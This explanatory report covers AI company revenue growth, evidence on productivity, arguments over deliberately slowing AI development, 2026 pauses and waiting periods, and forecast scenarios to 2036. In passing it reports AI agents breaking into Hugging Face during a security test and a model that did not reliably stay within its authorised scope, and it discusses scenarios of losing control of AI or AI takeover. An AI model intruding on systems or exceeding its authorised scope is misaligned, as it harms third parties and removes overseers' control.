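In spring 2026, Todd observed that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The two companies' combined growth had sped up from 3.2× in 2024 to 4.7× in 2025 and an annualized 8× in early 2026, because Anthropic was growing faster and its share of the total was rising. He asked whether Anthropic would keep up its pace after overtaking OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's. Anthropic's third-quarter growth, equivalent to 4.6× a year, was much closer to OpenAI's old pace. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, which is slower than linear growth. October's rise in the run rate suggests a slightly faster 4.9× a year.

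The next table extends the $81 billion run rate at three speeds and compares it with world output, held at $110 trillion a year.

| October | Growing 10× a year | Growing 4.9× a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2028 | 7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 2029 | 74% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2030 | over 700% | 41% | 1.2% |

The tenfold trend can't last until 2030, and it would already be extraordinary in 2028, when one company would be selling $8 trillion worth of AI a year. Growth of 4.9× a year would reach the limit only a year or two later. To stay below 5% of today's world output in October 2030, Anthropic would have to grow by less than 2.9× a year on average from now on. A much larger world economy would raise this limit, but AI would first have to cause much of that growth.

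Limited computing power may slow revenue growth earlier. Todd doubted there was enough to sustain the pace of early 2026. The Business Times reports that Anthropic earned less revenue per dollar of computing capacity in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The prospectus warns that the growth rate may not be sustainable.

If revenue only doubled every year, it would still grow exponentially and reach $1.3 trillion in 2030. AI could therefore become one of the world's largest industries within the decade even if its growth rate fell sharply.

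### What firms have gained so far

If AI has had little effect on firms' results, there are at least three possible reasons. Firms may still use it too little, they may be paying to reorganise before the benefits arrive, or AI may not help them much. The most useful evidence comes from firms that have already built AI into their work, because slow adoption can't explain a small gain among them.

Slow diffusion fits the executives' answers best. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if it made them twice as fast during that time, they would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They expect AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

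McKinsey's findings are harder to explain by slow diffusion alone. The share of respondents who say AI is scaling across their enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may still be investing, since they pay for software and training before they cut costs or gain sales. The benefits may also be weak, and a few more years of profit figures should help to distinguish these two explanations. Competition could also explain the pattern, because if all the firms in an industry pass their savings on to customers, none of them reports a higher profit even though AI has worked.

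Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law predicts about this gap between activity and releases if writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, because making that part 2.8 times as fast makes the whole 1.3 times as fast. The download figures are better evidence that the benefits are weak so far, because they suggest that much of the extra software found few users. But a program written for one company's own use may save that company money without anyone downloading it.

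National productivity statistics can't yet show whether AI's benefits are weak or merely late. The share of working hours that AI saves rose by about 0.8 points in the 18 months to May 2026. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, AI would add about half a point to yearly productivity growth, which has averaged roughly 2% in the United States since the Second World War. Quarterly figures often swing by more than half a point for unrelated reasons, and statisticians revise them later. The AI100 panel found no effect in macroeconomic data, but at the current level of use one would expect that result in either case.

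## Whether a slower pace can be chosen

Power shortages and cautious hospitals slow AI down without anyone intending it. Companies and governments can also slow it down on purpose, and some did in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Many people think deliberate restraint can never achieve much more than that, because whoever slows down loses the lead to a rival.

### The argument from competition

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused. Suppose two AI developers can each race or slow down. The invented numbers below rate each outcome for one of them.

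| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

In either column of the table, racing earns one point more than slowing down. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. The same table could describe the United States and China, and no higher authority could make them keep an agreement to slow down. On this argument, AI will keep growing at full speed until chips, power or money run out.

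The payoffs may be wrong, however. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that the winner of an AI race, unlike that of an ordinary arms race, might be the AI itself. Suppose that any race, even by a single developer, has a probability p of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing against a rival that slows down is then worth 4 × (1 − p), which is less than 3 if p is above 25%. A developer that believes p is that high should slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, but should still race if it expects its rival to race. If both developers believe this, they mainly need a reason to trust each other. But developers disagree about p, and one that puts it at 1% still faces the original dilemma.

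Caution can also help a company recruit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore thinks, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that the strategy draws rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence.

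Developers can trust each other only if they can check what the others are doing. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every leading company, with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that outsiders can estimate a developer's pace if it lets them in. Checking on a developer in an unwilling country is much harder, because satellites can spot a data centre that draws a gigawatt but can't detect a better algorithm.

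The number of developers matters too, since two can reach an agreement more easily than twenty. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate and that others will struggle to catch up. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. It also reports Amodei's estimate that the gap between the leading US developers seldom exceeds a few months, and that Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most. A company that stopped alone would therefore lose its lead within months, and the United States would lose its lead within about a year if it did the same. Competition lets either hold back, but only for a limited time.

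Whether that is enough time depends on the goal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. The lead may also be less secure than it looks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to take over AI research, and maybe the model itself.

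The rising cost of the largest training runs keeps the number of developers small, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China help preserve the American lead. But a capability that only the richest companies can afford today soon becomes cheap. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of about 140 in three years. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $7 million. Governments could more easily slow the few companies at the frontier than keep everyone else from reaching capabilities those companies already have.

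### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace disputes that the world has to develop every valuable technology. Her counterexamples include human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. The US drug regulator banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Small obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume.

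The reasons for holding back differ from case to case. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise, and Concorde, which carried passengers until 2003, had no successor. The ban is only part of the explanation, because Concorde also burned so much fuel that few routes could cover the cost. Trump ordered the ban's repeal in 2025. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, while France went on getting most of its electricity from reactors and China built more of them. Restraint has been most complete in editing the genes of human embryos, which countries barely pursue even though, as Grace notes, they have no explicit agreement and might gain an advantage over others. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

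None of these choices exposed a country to a sudden loss. Germans may pay more for electricity than they would with reactors, but French reactors don't give France control over Germany. Any advantage a rival gained from gene-edited children would take about twenty years to arrive, because the children would have to grow up first. A lead in AI can bring benefits within months, and governments expect it to have military value. Most of Grace's cases are therefore good evidence that people can forgo profits, but weaker evidence that they can forgo power over a rival.

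Nuclear weapons are a closer match in that respect. Almost every country has gone without them, partly because inspectors can track uranium. Governments could track advanced AI chips in a similar way, since they come from a handful of factories. But the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons didn't keep the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads. A given number of chips also becomes more useful each year, unlike a given amount of uranium.

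Grace also criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. This is a weakness in the argument from competition, because a two-year slowdown may be possible even if nobody can stop AI development permanently.

### Pausing, pacing and capping

A pause shifts a growth curve to later dates, pacing makes it less steep, and a cap limits how high it can rise. The table starts from a time horizon of one working week, with an assumed doubling time of four months without any of these measures.

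| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 8 weeks | 64 weeks | 512 weeks |
| One-year pause, then the old pace | 1 week | 8 weeks | 64 weeks |
| Half the growth rate | 2.8 weeks | 8 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Cap at 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

The one-year pause gives up three doublings and delays every later milestone by a year. Halving the growth rate lengthens the doubling time to eight months and cuts yearly growth from eightfold to about 2.8-fold. Each milestone then takes twice as long to reach, so one that was three months away is delayed by three months and one that was three years away by three years. If a dangerous capability is less than a year away, the pause therefore delays it longer than halving the growth rate would, but the reverse is true if it is further off.

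The pause in the table is simpler than a real one would be. If developers stopped training large models but kept buying chips and collecting ideas, they could catch up quickly afterwards and would lose much less than three doublings. To lower the slope permanently, a policy has to slow the research itself. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. If those limits held the growth of that computing power to what better chips provide on a flat budget, progress would run at between a fifth and a half of its former pace, according to the slowdown calculations for computing power.

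The simplest cap on AI capabilities is a ban. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed an adjustable cap in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman says society could raise these limits as safety measures improve and people become more capable. Capabilities would then rise in steps, staying flat until developers met the conditions for the next increase.

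A cap on AI capabilities needs a unit of measurement, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

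Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that companies' perplexity scores may be hard to compare because their models train on different data and split text into different units. A more serious problem, which Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's own chart despite being almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models went from handling tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours, mostly because they learned to reason. A perplexity cap just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

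### What happened in 2026

The US government showed in 2026 that it could restrain AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These interventions affect who can use a finished model, but they don't necessarily slow work on the next one.

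On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

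OpenAI went further that summer, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. In August, it suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

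Amodei joined the calls for slower progress on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that this would be legally difficult without government support. Altman and Elon Musk backed his call within days, though neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

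Governments were less willing to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts, because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, which profits from new data centres, had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

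The most recent steps came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next major model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, while smaller-scale research continued.

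Anthropic also introduced a waiting period, during which a new model that advances the frontier may not help with research on future models, except for safety work. It lasts 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would let at most six generations of models a year each help build the next, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26, far more than any developer produces now. The rule would therefore matter most if AI took over the research and new generations began to follow each other very quickly.

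Lifland's group estimated how long each measure would delay an AI that fully automates AI research and a later AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. They assumed that the waiting periods apply throughout the takeoff and that the longer one applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
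| 60-to-90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The model isn't very reliable, and in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's November report implies. But it would have to underestimate the effect of Anthropic's 14-day rule by a factor of more than ten for the rule to produce Amodei's extra year. Even the proposed law would add much less than a year on its own.

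Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would start with a pause on all AI research and development, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would run such a system and that rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents shut out newcomers.

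Most of the year's restraint was short or partial. OpenAI restarted its large training run in August, and by 22 November its perplexity chart included GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model, so the September pause hadn't prevented it from having better models. Embedded evaluators have lasted longer, and Anthropic has begun working with them. Anthropic's delays were still in force at the start of December, but the company had just listed its shares and had new investors to satisfy.

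No measured trend has slowed. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and OpenAI reports that its perplexity curve "accelerated steeply" in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly due to measurement error, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

Pauses this short would be hard to detect anyway. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves it 8% shorter than it would have been, and a six-week stop leaves it 21% shorter. METR's estimates for the newest models are far too imprecise to show either difference. A year at half the growth rate would leave the horizon about 65% shorter, and estimates for several new models would be much more likely to reveal that difference.

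## Fast and slow scenarios for the next ten years

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. In scenarios for the same period from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These ranges rule out very little, and they mainly concern what the models can do. Including adoption gives four scenarios for 2036. AI could speed up its own development, keep doubling in capability at today's rate, improve more slowly as chips and electricity run short, or improve quickly while firms adopt it slowly.

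### AI that speeds up its own development

The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI agents take over programming and then research, and far exceed human ability by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down in time to keep control. Both endings assume that AI speeds up AI research enough for the process to sustain itself.

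The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast more than once. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the project expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median estimate was about 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

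On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues wrote new forecasts that assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. From METR's results, they inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

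They reached their dates by several methods.

| Method | What it does | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point | Assumes that each point speeds up research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
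| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff productivity | Extends employees' own estimates exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Many forecasters think it is the main thing people still contribute. The date depends on how good the models' taste already is. On the typical path that survives the filter, AI's taste matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, a higher level than in the simple extrapolation.

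The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different values for uncertain quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast dates moved later.

Lifland and colleagues admit that their model had made the speed-up look unlikely. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave it less than a 4% chance in August. Filtering assumes that the model is sound and that something it rated unlikely has happened, but the model could also be wrong. Suppose somebody in August thought there was a 10% chance that the model was wrong, and that a better model would give the speed-up a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, that person should raise the 10% to about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and found several candidates, but reached no strong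 conclusion.

The methods agree closely, but most of them use data from Anthropic, much of it from the past year, so a mistake about Anthropic's pace would shift nearly all the dates together. Thomas Kwa's simpler eight-parameter model, which METR published in February, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. The difference between that forecast and METR's later assessment shows how much the dates depend on nine months of news.

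Other people who follow AI risk also moved their dates forward in November. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls an overthrow so soon an outlier view even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years. It also quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Mowshowitz thinks some forecasters are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as their main expectation rather than a possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if AI still couldn't take over AI research by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down.

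### Doubling at today's rate

In this scenario, the growth rate changes little. According to notes on a talk from AI Engineer (2025), Becker, a co-author of the forecast on compute slowdowns, considers straight lines on logarithmic charts a useful default because they have lasted through large changes in scale. Becker accepts that growth could speed up or slow down, and thinks the default is reasonable only while AI can't sustain its own progress through software alone.

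The date of a milestone depends heavily on the doubling time. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* assumed that the 80% time horizon would double every 170 days and reach one working month in four years, or about 2029. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it will reach one working month in spring 2028.

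The 50% horizon is longer. The Information's report on GPT-6 Astra implies that it was one working week in November 2026. From there, doubling every four months would bring it to a working year in autumn 2028 and a 40-year career in mid-2030. On real work inside AI companies, the same milestones would come about 20 months later if Naam's estimate of the gap is right and the gap stays constant.

By November 2036, the horizon would have doubled 30 times, or grown about a billionfold, to some 20 million working years. Nobody could test an AI on a task that long, and it's hard to say what such a task would be. The time horizon would therefore have stopped being a useful measure years earlier, even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

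Ten years of steady doubling would also take some luck. Computing power can't grow fivefold a year far into the 2030s, so AI's contribution to research would have to grow by just enough to make up for the slower growth in compute. Progress would slow if that contribution grew by less, and speed up if it grew by much more. Redwood Research forecasts that compute growth will slow at about the time AI can do month-long tasks, and that automation will start to speed up research substantially around then too.

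### Slower growth as inputs tighten

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2028. After that, compute grows only as fast as better chips allow on a flat budget, while the number of human researchers keeps rising, and the doubling time lengthens to 13 months. Year-long tasks still come in autumn 2028, but career-long ones come around the end of 2033 instead of mid-2030. Growth in this scenario is still exponential, and much faster than most experts expected in the largest survey of 2026.

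The survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel whether most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

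The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is easy to misread. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in about 2057. On a similar milestone, the AI Futures Project gives 35% to 65% before 2028. Part of the difference comes from the panel's question, which requires a product on sale at a reasonable price and a majority who agree about it. But these conditions are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly thirty years.

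On average, the same experts still gave a 35% chance that AI's effects by 2040 would resemble those of a technology of the century, such as electricity. They gave another 35% chance to something bigger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

The medians on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, are much earlier. In late July 2026, they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass a set of language tests, an exam and a video game, while the stronger one also has to assemble a model car. Neither has to outperform professionals in every occupation. The Metaculus medians and the panel's answers both predate METR's November assessment, so they don't reflect the wider group of forecasters' reaction to it.

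### Fast models, slow uptake

Models can also improve as fast as in the doubling scenario while most organisations change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The share of working hours that Americans spend using AI rose by only about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2024 and August 2026. At that rate, it would be 11% in 2036.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known estimate of how limited use of AI would affect the economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This rule is accurate for small changes.

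To find the share of tasks, Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy. He assumes that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the cost saving, he takes two experiments in which AI cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. The result is

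4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are unusually easy to learn.

The multiplication seems sound, but all its inputs describe early AI. The experiments used chatbots from before 2024, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs.

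| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1 point |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3 points |

The last two rows are only rough, because they apply a rule for small changes to large ones. Most published estimates for the next ten years lie between the first row and a little above the third. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. They also cite a Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise US output by only 1.5% by 2035.

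### The assumption behind explosive growth

Some economic models allow growth many times faster than any in history. They start from a standard formula for output, such as

output = A × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

where A stands for the level of technology. If a country doubles its machines and buildings but has the same number of workers, its output rises by only 32%. Each further doubling of capital adds 32% again but takes twice as much investment as the one before, so investment alone can't keep growth high.

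If AI can do everything workers do, investment can double labour as well as capital, and output doubles too. Some of the extra output can pay for AI researchers who improve the level of technology, A. If they raise A by 10%, output rises to 2.2 times its old level, so there is more to invest per unit of capital than before. Growth then speeds up with every round, as in hyperbolic growth.

In the models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth can become explosive if AI automates all production and research. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks come to limit the whole economy, however cheap everything else gets. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in 2024 and, according to Karger and colleagues, put the odds of it happening by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone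 develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation, physical limits and failures to control AI as reasons it might not happen.

The two sides therefore disagree about how much human work AI can replace, and especially about whether it can replace nearly all of it, including research. Acemoglu assumes AI will take over about 5% of tasks in ten years, while the share is close to 100% in the explosive models. If AI took over half of all working time by 2036, output could at most double under Amdahl's law, which would be growth of about 7% a year. This assumes that research isn't automated and that the work humans still do strictly limits output.

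Most economists expect much less, even if AI becomes extremely capable. In the rapid scenario, one of three that Karger and colleagues described for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, their median forecast for growth was 3.3% a year by 2030, and AI specialists' was 3.7%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. For 2050, the forecasts were 3.5% and 5.3%. By comparison, the American economy grew by about 4% a year during the boom after the Second World War.

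Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, rather than about how soon such AI will exist. A forecaster can therefore accept every date in the AI Futures update and still expect ordinary growth. But it's unclear how many of the economists took the rapid scenario literally. An AI that does years of research in days and robots that can work in any factory would seem to remove most of the bottlenecks that usually keep growth near 3%.

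The slow scenario still includes progress. In it, AI completes half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, as cheaply and reliably as people do. Anyone who thought progress was about to stop had no scenario to choose that matched their view.

### The scenarios side by side

In the next table, S marks sourced entries and A marks calculated ones. The adoption figures start from the Census Bureau's 24.6% of US firms in October 2026 and extend the logistic curve that fitted the recent surveys. The assumed speed of adoption is twice the present speed in the first scenario, the present speed in the next two and half the present speed in the last.

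| Scenario | Capability | US firms using AI | US economic growth | Economy in 2036 (2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-accelerating progress | AI able to take over AI research in 2027 (S) | Half by the end of 2027, nearly all by 2036 (A) | Over 18% a year after AGI (S) | 395 (A) |
| Doubling every four months | Year-long tasks in autumn 2028, career-long ones in mid-2030 (A) | Half by early 2029, 98% by 2036 (A) | 3.3% to 3.7% (S) | 138 to 144 (A) |
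| Slower growth from 2029 | Year-long tasks in autumn 2028, career-long ones around the end of 2033 (A) | Half by early 2029, 98% by 2036 (A) | 2.5% (S) | 128 (A) |
| Fast capability, slow uptake | Same as with doubling every four months (A) | Half by mid-2031, 78% by 2036 (A) | 2.07% (A) | 123 (A) |

The 18% comes from the economist Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, which Karger and colleagues cite. It is a figure for productivity, so using it for total output is a simplification. Its start in late 2028, after two years at 2.5%, is an assumption. The second row uses the forecast growth rates for 2030 under rapid progress, and the third uses the median forecast with no scenario specified, which is 2.5%. The last row adds Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to a typical official forecast of 2%. The matches are approximate because none of these forecasters had exactly these scenarios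 in mind.

Nearly every firm would use AI by 2036 in all of the first three scenarios, so the share of firms that use it barely distinguishes them. But in one scenario AI would do most office work, and in another it might still mostly help people do that work.

Slow adoption reduces output less than one might expect in this table. With equally capable AI, the economy is 12% to 17% larger in the second scenario than in the last. The economy in the first scenario is almost three times as large as in the second, so most of the range in output depends on whether the economic models that predict explosive growth are right.

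### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. Its authors graded it in February 2026 and found that progress had run at about two thirds of the predicted pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places in mid-2027 would happen in autumn 2028. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the authors moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

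The 65% combines very different results. According to an exchange of comments on Second Thoughts, it mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it, but the research speed-up was at only 17%. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. If METR's November assessment is right, the research speed-up, which had lagged furthest behind, has since moved ahead of schedule. The gap between the two figures could also mean that the speed-up is hard to measure and that either figure might be far off.

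Kokotajlo also wrote a forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years since. One good forecast is a reason to listen to Kokotajlo, but his date for superhuman AI research moved by more than a year between August and November 2026.

Larger groups of experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about catastrophic risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%.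 Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

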